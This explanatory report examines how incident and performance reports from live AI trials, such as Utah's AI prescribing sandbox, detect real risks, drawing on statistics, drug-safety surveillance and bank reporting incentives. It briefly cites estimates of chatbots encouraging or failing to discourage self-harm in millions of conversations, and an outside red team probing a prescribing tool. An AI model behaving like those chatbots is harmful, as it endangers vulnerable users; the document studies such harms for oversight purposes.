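# Which incident and performance reports from live AI trials detect real risks

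## What live AI trials report and what counts as detecting a risk

A live AI trial is the use of an AI system on real people or in real surroundings, under limits on scale, time or scope, so that its operator or a regulator can learn from it. Examples include self-driving cars carrying passengers in a few city districts, software reading scans in a handful of hospitals, and a bank trying an automated adviser on some of its customers. During the trial, the operator usually has to report how the system is performing and what has gone wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems need watching after release as well as before it because controlled tests cover the failures that testers anticipated, while real use adds attacks, unplanned uses and new behaviour. Regulators count on reports to catch these. Judging how well the reports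 do so requires some vocabulary and a standard of success, which are easier to understand through a particular trial.

### An acne trial in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a trial in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and writes the patient's first prescription for it. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the price starts at $4.99 a month and that physician review has three stages. The trial is part of a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets firms test products on real users under agreed limits and reporting requirements. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months from the day Nolla makes the software available to customers.

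According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software may treat only low-acuity acne and prescribe only topical medicines, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer to a human anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The office calls these rules hard stops. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Once physicians and software have agreed in at least 95% of cases, across hundreds of cases and with no missed hard stops, the company can apply to switch to weekly physician review after the fact. In the last stage, physicians audit a monthly sample of at least 10%.

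Nolla sends the state performance reports and incident reports. The performance reports are a monthly safety summary and a quarterly operational report, which cover how often physicians agreed with the software, a log of hard stops, the share of cases that went to a human, and users' complaints. Incident reports are due within 24 hours of a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event. Such an event also immediately pauses the software's independent prescribing, and a physician must again review every case. For a self-driving company, the equivalent reports cover miles driven and crashes.

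Performance figures can be exact without showing whether patients are at risk. Doctronic, another company in the sandbox, has software that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in its first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in roughly one case out of fifteen (9% of 72%), the software recommended renewal and the reviewing doctor did not agree. The figures don't show which of them was right, or whether any patient would have been harmed.

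### Incidents, near misses and denominators

Suppose Nolla's software prescribes clindamycin gel to a patient whose record shows an allergy to it, and the patient breaks out in a severe rash. This is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If the pharmacist spots the allergy and withholds the gel, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. "Adverse event" is a broader medical term for any harmful event during treatment or device use, whether or not the treatment caused it. If a patient gets hives from shellfish while using the gel, that is also an adverse event. Doctors report such events without settling the cause because they often cannot determine it from a single patient.

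Definitions of "incident" differ on whether they include near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include them, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers contribute to. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm that has happened. The European Union's AI Act mostly takes the OECD's approach, while California's law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also covers a few kinds of event that precede any harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Where only harm counts, the error the pharmacist caught goes unreported, even though the same software fault caused the rash.

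The significance of three rashes depends on how many patients were treated. That number is the denominator, the amount of use over which incidents are counted. For cars it would be miles driven, and for a lender it would be decisions made. Even three rashes in a hundred patients may be unremarkable, because acne gels irritate skin no matter who prescribes them. The background rate is how often the same harm occurs without the system under trial, in this case among similar patients who got the same gel from a dermatologist.

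Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of incidents runs three quantities together. Written out:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

A rise on the left side of the equation can come from any of the three terms on the right. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these terms for chatbots. They estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations with US users seeking support over them in 2024 and in 4 million in 2025. But the total number of such support conversations grew faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate relies on figures that OpenAI published for ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated to every other chatbot.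 Their model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

A trial can learn of harms through passive reporting or active surveillance. Passive reporting relies on people to notice and report events, as when a patient with a rash writes to customer support. Active surveillance searches records, samples cases or questions users on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. For example, a company might message every patient after two weeks to ask about their skin. One trial can use both methods. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires active surveillance: Doctronic must send the state excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases every month. But it relies on passive reporting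 for harm, requiring the company to report any adverse health outcome from a renewal of which it "becomes aware". The clause doesn't require Doctronic to ask patients about harm, so the company may never learn of a patient who feels ill and sees a different doctor. The clause also sets no deadline for reporting, whereas Nolla has 24 hours.

### Six filters between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to an entry in a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, any of which can keep the patient's rash out of the database.

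1. Detection: the harm has to occur in a form that somebody can notice. A rash is easy. An emergent harm, one that appears only through scale, repeated use or interaction between systems, is much harder. If the software prescribed antibiotic gel a little too readily to thousands of people, resistant bacteria could spread without a single prescription looking wrong.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise the harm as a failure of the AI. The patient may blame a new soap.
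3. Recording: someone has to write it down, and the record has to survive. A phone call to a support line may leave no trace.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach a person who reports it. A company can know about the rash and keep the knowledge to itself.
5. Capture: the database has to pick the report up. The big public databases draw mainly on news articles, and one rash is not news.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A definition that leaves out near misses drops the pharmacist's catch at this point.

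The losses multiply from one filter to the next. If each of the six filters passes half of what reaches it, then of 640 harmful events, 320 get through detection, 160 through attribution, 80 through recording, 40 through disclosure and 20 through capture, and 10 end up in the database, or about 1.6%. The halves are assumed to keep the arithmetic easy, but some of the results hold more generally. Repairing one filter so that it passes everything only doubles the yield, to 3.1%. Modest differences between kinds of event also become large by the last filter. If a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow, diffuse one has a 30% chance, then 53% of the dramatic failures reach the database and 0.07% of the slow ones do, a ratio of 729 to 1. This is one reason why public databases lean towards sudden and newsworthy harm.

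Yields can be far higher than this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US aviation regulator. With six filters in a row, an average of more than 98% of cases would have to pass each one to produce that yield. Bird strikes are easier to identify than bad prescriptions because the cause is seldom in doubt once someone has found the bird. They can also be reported through more channels, and at least ten other systems contributed reports alongside the main one.

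A live trial changes only some of the filters. A legal duty to report increases disclosure, because a company that has a record of the harm must now pass it on. Capture becomes nearly automatic because a regulator is expecting the report. The reporting threshold, the severity or type of event above which a report is compulsory, replaces scope. Detection and attribution improve only if someone looks for harm. Utah's two physicians review every early prescription and may well catch the allergy in the patient's record, but they will not catch a reaction that begins at home a week later.

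### Four questions for judging a reporting system

Drug trials, road tests and chatbots produce very different reports, but we can compare them by who noticed the failure first, how long it took to notice, what share of the reports were informative, and what decision changed.

A report detects a risk when it is what first alerts someone able to act. If a journalist or a patient's lawyer alerts them before the operator files its report, that report may still help establish the cause, but it did not detect the risk. Operators' own instruments miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services, where automated monitoring is standard, which found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

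Delays should be measured from the start of the failure, because a company can meet a 24-hour reporting deadline even if nobody noticed the failure for three months. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents has separate fields for the start date, end date and date of detection, which should make the delay in detection easy to calculate. Sidhu and colleagues object that the Commission has not formally defined these dates, so "end" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

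A report is informative if it changes a careful reader's estimate of the risk. One way to check is to ask whether the report would have been different if the system had been dangerous. "No serious incidents this month" is useful evidence if the company questioned every patient. If the company only waited for emails, it might well have written the same line whether or not the system was dangerous.

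A regulator can stop a trial, narrow it, change its terms or let it expand. Utah has set numerical thresholds in advance for some of these decisions. Legion Health's software renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000 before oversight drops to monthly random samples. Butalbital and flecainide are no longer on Doctronic's list of permitted drugs, and each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance to lighter review. Previously, 250 in total was enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced both changes without giving a reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether a report prompted them.

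Reporting is box-ticking when it fails the last two questions, meaning it meets the rule but rarely carries information that could change a decision. A year of uneventful reports from a safe system may change no decision, but it isn't box-ticking if the reports would have shown a bad month and somebody would have acted on it.

Doctronic's early months show how hard it can be to judge from outside whether a trial's reports detect real risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that, after about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incident from the company or the public. The company had also supplied analyses of cases in which software and clinicians disagreed, with risk ratings no higher than "minor-to-moderate". A separate report from an outside red team (testers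 who deliberately attack a system) revealed potential weaknesses under hostile use. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) rejected the state medical board's call to suspend the trial, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and it also mentioned the detailed monthly reports. Judging whether those reports were a formality would require knowing what figure in them would have led the state to suspend the trial.

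### Who reports to whom

Wei and Heim compared nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to volunteer their mistakes when they might be fined. A system's purpose therefore shapes who files reports, what triggers them and who reads them.

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who reads it |
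|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | The trial's sponsor, on information from treating doctors | A serious, unexpected adverse event that the drug may have caused | Drug regulator, ethics committees |
| Medical devices, including AI | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | Device regulator |
| Self-driving road tests | The company operating the cars | A crash; in some places also a calendar date, for mileage and driver takeovers | Road-safety and licensing authorities |
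| Financial sandboxes | The firm running the test | Milestones in a test plan agreed with the regulator | Financial regulator |
| Utah's AI sandbox (Nolla's terms) | The company | A calendar date; a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure | AI policy office and licensing division |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | A "serious incident", with 2, 10 or 15 days to report depending on the harm | National authorities |
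| California's frontier AI law | The developer | A "critical safety incident" | State emergency services office |
| Public incident databases | Volunteers, or software that scans the news | A published account of harm; in some databases also of near harm | Anyone |

Except for those in public databases, most of these reports go to an authority, not the public, and under the EU's rules they go to several authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody in the EU has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. Three national regulators could each hold one case of the same fault, and each could reasonably treat its case as isolated.

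## What sample size, background rates and incentives allow a report to show

A regulator that has every report from a trial must still interpret the number of incidents reported. That number is often zero, and simple probability limits how much reassurance the regulator can take from it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every patient runs the same small risk p of a serious harm, independently of the others, and that n patients have come through unharmed. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, the record would be a freak result, so statisticians rule out any p that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest risk that survives this test is the solution of

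(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If no events occur in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The numerator is 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. According to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, using a different confidence level can be useful in small pilot studies.

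The Utah trials look less reassuring after this calculation. Before Nolla Health's acne software moves to lighter review, it must go hundreds of cases without missing a patient it should have turned away. If it should have turned away all of 300 patients, a perfect score would still be compatible with a miss rate of 1%. In practice, most patients are eligible. If it should have turned away only 30 of the 300, n is 30, and the miss rate could be 10%.

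By the same formula, a trial needs about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, provided the operator hears of every case. If the operator hears of only 6% of cases, that is 6 per million users, and the trial needs 500,000 users.

A reporting rate of 6% is realistic for passive reporting in medicine. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies of how often doctors report adverse drug reactions. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The trial would need about 170,000 users if 82% of incidents went unreported, and 1.5 million if 98% did. Severe harm isn't reliably reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic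 epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of 674 episodes. But it also cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Wei and Heim cite a reporting rate of 91% for bird strikes, and at that rate 33,000 users would be enough.

An operator that doesn't know its reporting rate therefore can't tell what zero reports mean. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators advise companies not to use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. When a reaction is discovered only after approval, companies apply the rule of three to the earlier trials in which nobody had it, even though this can make the reaction look more common than it is.

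Road deaths are so rare that the rule requires very long test distances. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the numerator from 3 to 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. At the 50% confidence that the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would show that the injury rate was no higher than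 that of human drivers.

### Harms that also happen without the system

The rule of three works best for harms that almost never occur without the AI, because a single case is then enough to suggest a problem. Most harms also have other causes, so the operator has to detect an excess over the background rate.

Suppose a harm already strikes 1 person in 10,000 and faulty software doubles that rate. Among 90,000 users, we would expect 9 cases if the software is harmless and 18 if it is faulty. Chance alone will often produce 11 or 12 cases when 9 are expected, so the operator needs a higher threshold for raising an alarm. With a threshold of 15 cases, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a 4.1% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching the fault. Researchers conventionally aim for no more than 5% and at least 80%. Detecting a doubled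 rate therefore takes roughly nine expected background events, which in this example requires three times as many users as it takes to see a single case.

A doubling is a large effect, though. If software harms a fixed number of extra people, those extra cases become harder to detect as the background rate rises. The following figures are for software that harms one extra user in 10,000, and they use the same 5% and 80% standards.

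| Background rate of the harm | Users needed to notice the excess |
|---|---|
| None | 16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 640,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.2 million |

In the last row, the software would have harmed about 620 people, and another 62,000 would have come to the same harm without it. A doctor looking at one of these patients could not tell whether the software had caused the harm.

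These figures also assume that the operator knows the background rate exactly, but usually the operator has to measure it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 people given an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 such problems among patients of this kind, so they added a comparison group of similar size, and then a larger one from a different period. An AI trial without a comparison group has to take its background rate from elsewhere, and a small error in that rate can be larger than the excess in the lower rows of the table.

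### Watching the count as it grows

Operators want to check for harm before the 90,000th user, but testing the count every month creates twelve chances a year for a false alarm. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of harmless systems. The real figure is lower because each monthly total includes the earlier ones, but it is still well above 5%.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published a solution in 2011 for monitoring vaccines and drugs, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. At each check, the analyst compares c, the number of cases so far, with μ, the number that the background rate predicts. When c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

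c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

This statistic measures how much better a raised rate explains the number of cases than the background rate does. The analyst sets a limit in advance, high enough that a harmless system has a 5% chance of ever crossing it. If monitoring will end when the background rate predicts 20 cases, the limit is about 3.6.

Suppose 30,000 people have used the software, so that μ is 3. Eight cases give a statistic of 2.8, and monitoring continues. Nine cases give 3.9, and the alarm goes off after a third of the users that the single test required. In exchange for this earlier warning, the alarm requires 19 cases by the 90,000th user, whereas a single planned test would have required 15.

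The test needs the date of each event, the number of users up to that date, and a background rate that uses the same definition of harm. If a company reports incidents without usage figures, the regulator cannot calculate μ.

National regulators and public databases often have no usage figures. Disproportionality analysis works without them by comparing reports with other reports. For example, a regulator might hold 4,200 reports about AI prescribing tools, 200 of them about one product.

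| | Missed allergy | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other products | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |

Missed allergies make up 10% of this product's reports and 2% of other products' reports, which gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. A common screening rule flags a ratio of at least 2 if there are at least three cases and the chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from what chance would produce) is at least 4. This product meets the rule, with 20 cases and a chi-squared of about 50. Analysts treat the flag as a reason to read the 20 reports, since a news story about missed allergies could also have prompted people to file them.

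For this method, each report needs only the product's name and a consistent label for what went wrong. But anyone can change the ratio by changing the mix of reports. If the company files another 1,800 reports about slow loading and spelling mistakes, missed allergies fall to 1% of its total and the ratio drops to 0.5, which hides the signal even though patients are no safer. The ratio also fails if the other products run on the same underlying model, because they will have the same fault and the comparison will show nothing unusual.

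### Updates and copies

AI companies change their products while people are using them, whereas a drug stays chemically the same throughout a trial. These changes make calculations based on sample size less reliable.

A company that treats 5,000 patients a month and updates its model every two months treats 10,000 patients with each version. A clean record therefore shows only that a version's rate of harm is below about 1 in 3,300, and the company could continue for years without showing a rate below 1 in 10,000. It could combine the versions, but only by assuming that no update made the product more dangerous, which is part of what the record is meant to show. A compromise is to discount older evidence. If each version's patients count for half as much after every update, the total is 10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 and so on, which never exceeds 20,000, so the best bound the company can reach is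 about 1 in 6,700. The size of the discount is a judgement, and it should be smaller for a minor fix to the user interface than for a new model. To apply any discount, the regulator has to know which version was running when each event occurred. By the same reasoning, Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would have to drive for 12.5 years without a software change that might affect safety.

Copies of one model cause a different problem, because they tend to fail together when they meet the same trigger. Thirty thousand patients may then amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect,

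1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster. A ρ of 0 means that the cases are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they all fail or all succeed. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases they are worth.

Suppose the 30,000 patients attend 300 clinics, with 100 patients at each. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the trial provides about as much information as 5,000 independent patients would. A clean record then caps the risk at 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 10,000. In the extreme case, ρ is 1. For example, one clinic in 10,000 might store its allergy records in a format that the software misreads, endangering every patient there and nobody elsewhere. The average risk is still 1 in 10,000, but there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 clinics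 uses that format. The trial therefore has a 3% chance of exposing the harm, compared with 95% if the harm were independent across patients.

If the fault does appear, a hundred cases at one clinic will be much easier to recognise than a hundred scattered across the country. Reports of clustered failures therefore tend to come in a burst after a long quiet period, so the quiet period is poor evidence of safety.

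Predicting a new model's behavior from an old model's record is even harder, because all of the old model's cases then belong to one cluster. If the correlation within that cluster (ρ) is only 0.01, 30,000 cases provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

### How heavier fines can make reports less useful

None of these calculations account for how penalties influence what operators choose to report. The most developed theory of this problem comes from banking. Banks must send the authorities a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. They risk a fine if they fail to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but face no penalty for reporting an innocent one.

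*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank decides whether to report a transaction to the government. The bank can pay to examine the transaction, which gives it an imperfect sign of whether it is money laundering. It then decides whether to pay to file a report. The report can't convey how suspicious the bank was, so the government learns only that the bank filed one. The government decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report.

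In an invented example of this effect, 1% of transactions involve money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a bad signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a good signal has a 0.11% chance. As long as the bank reports only transactions with bad signals, a reported transaction is about eight times as likely to be laundering as the average transaction.

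Suppose a report costs $100 and investigators catch 1% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. The bank's expected penalty for not reporting a transaction with a good signal is 0.00112 × 0.01 × the fine. This exceeds $100 once the fine passes about $8.9 million, and above that the bank saves money by reporting everything. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering is then 1%, the same as before anyone examined it. Very small fines also fail, because if each examination costs $1, it is cheaper for the bank to skip examinations and risk a fine below about $130,000.

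In the model, prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first, then fall back to the level they would have had with no reports. Society is then worse off than it would be without fines, because banks have paid for examinations and reports that help nobody. Cheaper reporting makes this more likely. If a report costs $1, the bank starts reporting everything at a fine of about $89,000. Takáts also concluded, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as the harm from laundering grows, because the government will then investigate harder, which already makes it riskier for banks not to report. He proposed lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for every report.

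These remedies fit AI trials poorly. Takáts treated the bank as an honest informant about its customers, whereas an AI company reports on itself. The company has reasons to stay silent that the bank in the model lacks, such as the risk that a regulator will pause its trial. A lower fine or a filing fee could therefore suppress reports of real failures. The model fits better where filing is easy and does the company no harm, as with trivial malfunctions or the routine safety notices that drug companies send during trials.

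### Evidence from the banks

American figures up to 2004 fit the theory. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives the reports, levied fines of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Takáts found that banks' annual filings grew more than twice as fast after 2001 as in the late 1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained at the time that banks were filing to protect themselves, whether or not a transaction was suspicious.

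Other explanations fit the same figures. Prosecutions may have fallen because investigators moved to terrorism cases after September 2001. Filings by banks and similar institutions rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Officials and bankers who spoke to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) attributed most of the rise to public enforcement against a few banks, as Takáts would predict, and to software that flagged far more unusual activity than staff had noticed by hand. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that banks under pressure to make profits become lax about reporting, attract criminal customers and end up with more suspicious activity. On that account, a high count reflects more crime, and fear of fines isn't needed to explain it.

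Testing the theory properly requires a measure of the reports' quality. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, provides one by rating the risk of each from 0 to 5. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used data on 736 banks from 2012 and 2013 to compare banks before and after inspections with similar banks that inspectors had not visited. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterwards, and the increase came mainly from banks against which the supervisors took some action. High-risk and low-risk reports rose by similar amounts, and the high-risk share showed no significant change, whereas the extra reports would have been mostly low-risk if the banks had been crying wolf.

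This is the best evidence against a simple reading of Takáts, but it doesn't refute his model. The "action" could be anything from a letter of reprimand to a fine, and Gara and colleagues had too little data to separate them. The model also predicts that pressure improves reporting until fines become excessive, and Italian banks may not have reached that point. Gara and colleagues cite a comparison by Unger and van Waarden that suggests the same. After the Netherlands and the United States both began asking banks to use more judgement, reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on education, but only more numerous in the United States, where penalties were harsher.

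dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italy's own move to that approach and concluded that its bankers probably were crying wolf. The share of analysed reports that the intelligence unit dismissed rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009. But it fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4% in 2011, which dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute to a new computer system at the unit. Their regressions add little, because they measure each province's reporting standard partly from its number of reports and then relate it to the number of reports. A brief wave of poor reports while banks learned the new rules would explain the dismissals equally well.

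The gap between reports received and reports analysed grew from 7.7% of those received in 2008 to 37.4% in 2011, then fell to 7.5% a year later, once the new system was running. For a time, even a good report might have waited unread. Large districts of the US Internal Revenue Service download thousands of reports a month, and one of its investigators says in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." So the volume at which reports stop being useful depends on the reader's capacity as well as the sender's honesty.

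Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened that year had at least one financial filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% began with one, so the filings supported cases far more often than they started them. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 people who search its database, and 90% said the data helped them find new leads, but people who find the database useless are less likely to use it and so to be surveyed. Agencies usually don't record whether a particular report helped, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports were worth filing.

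Reports can also lose their value even when no one raises false alarms. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, and they filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the filings.

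American regulators are moving in the direction Takáts recommended. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) describes proposals under which bank supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to isolated or technical ones. But unless agencies start recording which reports they use, nobody will be able to tell whether the change has made reports more informative.

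### When a measure becomes a target

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell described a more general problem, now known as Campbell's law. The more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Takáts's theory concerns how many reports people file when they can be punished for not reporting, while Campbell's law applies to any figure with consequences attached, including a performance score that carries no fines.

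The cash threshold has caused this kind of distortion. Launderers know the rule, so they split large deposits into smaller ones just below $10,000. But banks can spot signs of this, and about 1.25 million of the suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned it. The threshold became a worse measure of large cash movements, but also a source of evidence about people trying to hide them.

The Italian inspections are a closer parallel to an operator that grades its own performance, because the banks attach their own risk rating to each report. After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk, so by their own grading their reports had improved. The intelligence unit's ratings of the reports showed no significant improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have tried harder and sincerely believed they were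 finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they were. The data do not show which explanation is right, but either way a supervisor who saw only the banks' ratings would have been misled.

In Utah's trials, a company's progress depends partly on how often physicians agree with its software. Legion Health's first threshold is more than 98% agreement over 250 renewals, so a fifth disagreement would keep the company from advancing. A physician who knows this rule and is unsure about a renewal has a reason to agree with the software. The state could check for this by having outside physicians review a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first physician's decision or the software's.

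## Controlled experiments on how harms are looked for

The number of harms a trial records depends partly on how people look for them. Experiments can measure this effect by randomly varying the method of looking while keeping the risk the same.

### Open questions and checklists

Bent, Padula and Avins tested whether the type of questionnaire affects how many adverse events patients report in *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events* (2006). Their 214 participants were men with enlarged prostates who had joined a drug trial and had so far taken only placebo pills, for a month. Each man was randomly given one of three questionnaires, with about 70 men per group. Two of the questionnaires asked open questions, and the third was a checklist of common side effects. The two open-question groups reported 11 and 14 adverse events, and the checklist group reported 238. In the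 open-question groups, 14% and 13% of the men reported at least one event, compared with 77% in the checklist group.

The drug caused none of the 238 events, because nobody had taken it yet. They were background events, plus any complaints that the list suggested. The experiment compared counts and did not establish whether any of the extra events were serious. But it shows that asking two groups different questions can badly distort a comparison. If a company gave its users a checklist and took its background rate from a study with open questions, it could find events at about twenty times that rate even if its product were harmless.

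In practice, researchers ask different questions about harms. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* surveyed 39 malaria trials and found that researchers asked only general questions in 7, asked only about specific symptoms or parts of the body in 10, and did both in 12.

Other studies disagree about whether the extra events matter. *How experiences become data* examined two trials of malaria and HIV drugs in which checklists found more than a general question did, and long interviews found more still. None of this extra information changed which events the staff blamed on the drugs. The paper adds, however, that a drug's effect might appear only when analysts pool many events that each looked unrelated to the drug. *Using novel Canadian resources to improve medication reconciliation at discharge* cites a more worrying result: interviews with patients found 28% more adverse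 events than their medical charts did, and 13% of these were serious. *Comparing patient-reported hospital adverse events with medical record review* (Weissman, Schneider and Weingart, 2008) found an even larger gap in Massachusetts. Nearly 23% of hospital patients reported a complication when asked, while record reviewers found complications in about 11%, according to *Surveying Patients Can Help Reduce Occurrences Of Adverse Events In Hospitals*.

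### Weekly questions for cancer patients

Finding more harm is useful only if someone can act on it. Ethan Basch and colleagues tested this with 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced solid tumours at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. One randomly chosen group received a weekly email asking about 12 common symptoms of treatment, as *Remote Oncology Care* describes. The software emailed a nurse if a symptom was severe or had become much worse, and doctors saw a summary at appointments. The other group received usual care.

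Quality of life improved for 34% of the patients who got weekly questions and 18% of the others. Fewer of the patients who got the questions went to an emergency department (34% against 41%). *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* gives the survival figures from the two papers by Basch and colleagues. In the 2016 paper, 75% of the patients who got the questions were alive after a year, compared with 69% of those under usual care. In the 2017 paper, median survival was 31.2 months with the questions and 26.0 months under usual care.

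The trial tested the questions and the nurses' responses together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But usual care left plenty of room for improvement. Basch, Charlot and Dueck (2020), in *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems*, cite studies in which care teams missed up to half of their patients' symptoms.

Later trials gave mixed results on survival. One by Denis and colleagues found a gain of seven months, while one by Zhang and colleagues was too imprecise to show a benefit or a harm. *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening on the Survival of People* (Caminiti, Maglietta and colleagues, 2022) pooled six studies, which leaned towards longer survival but were too few to settle the question. The final results of PRO-TECT, a larger trial by Basch's group with 1,191 patients at 52 American practices,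 were published in 2025 and showed no significant difference in survival, although patients went longer before their first emergency visit. The evidence that regular questions reveal symptoms is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prolong life.

### Several ways of looking in the same Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built several searches for harm into a live AI trial. Its software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics for about eleven weeks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

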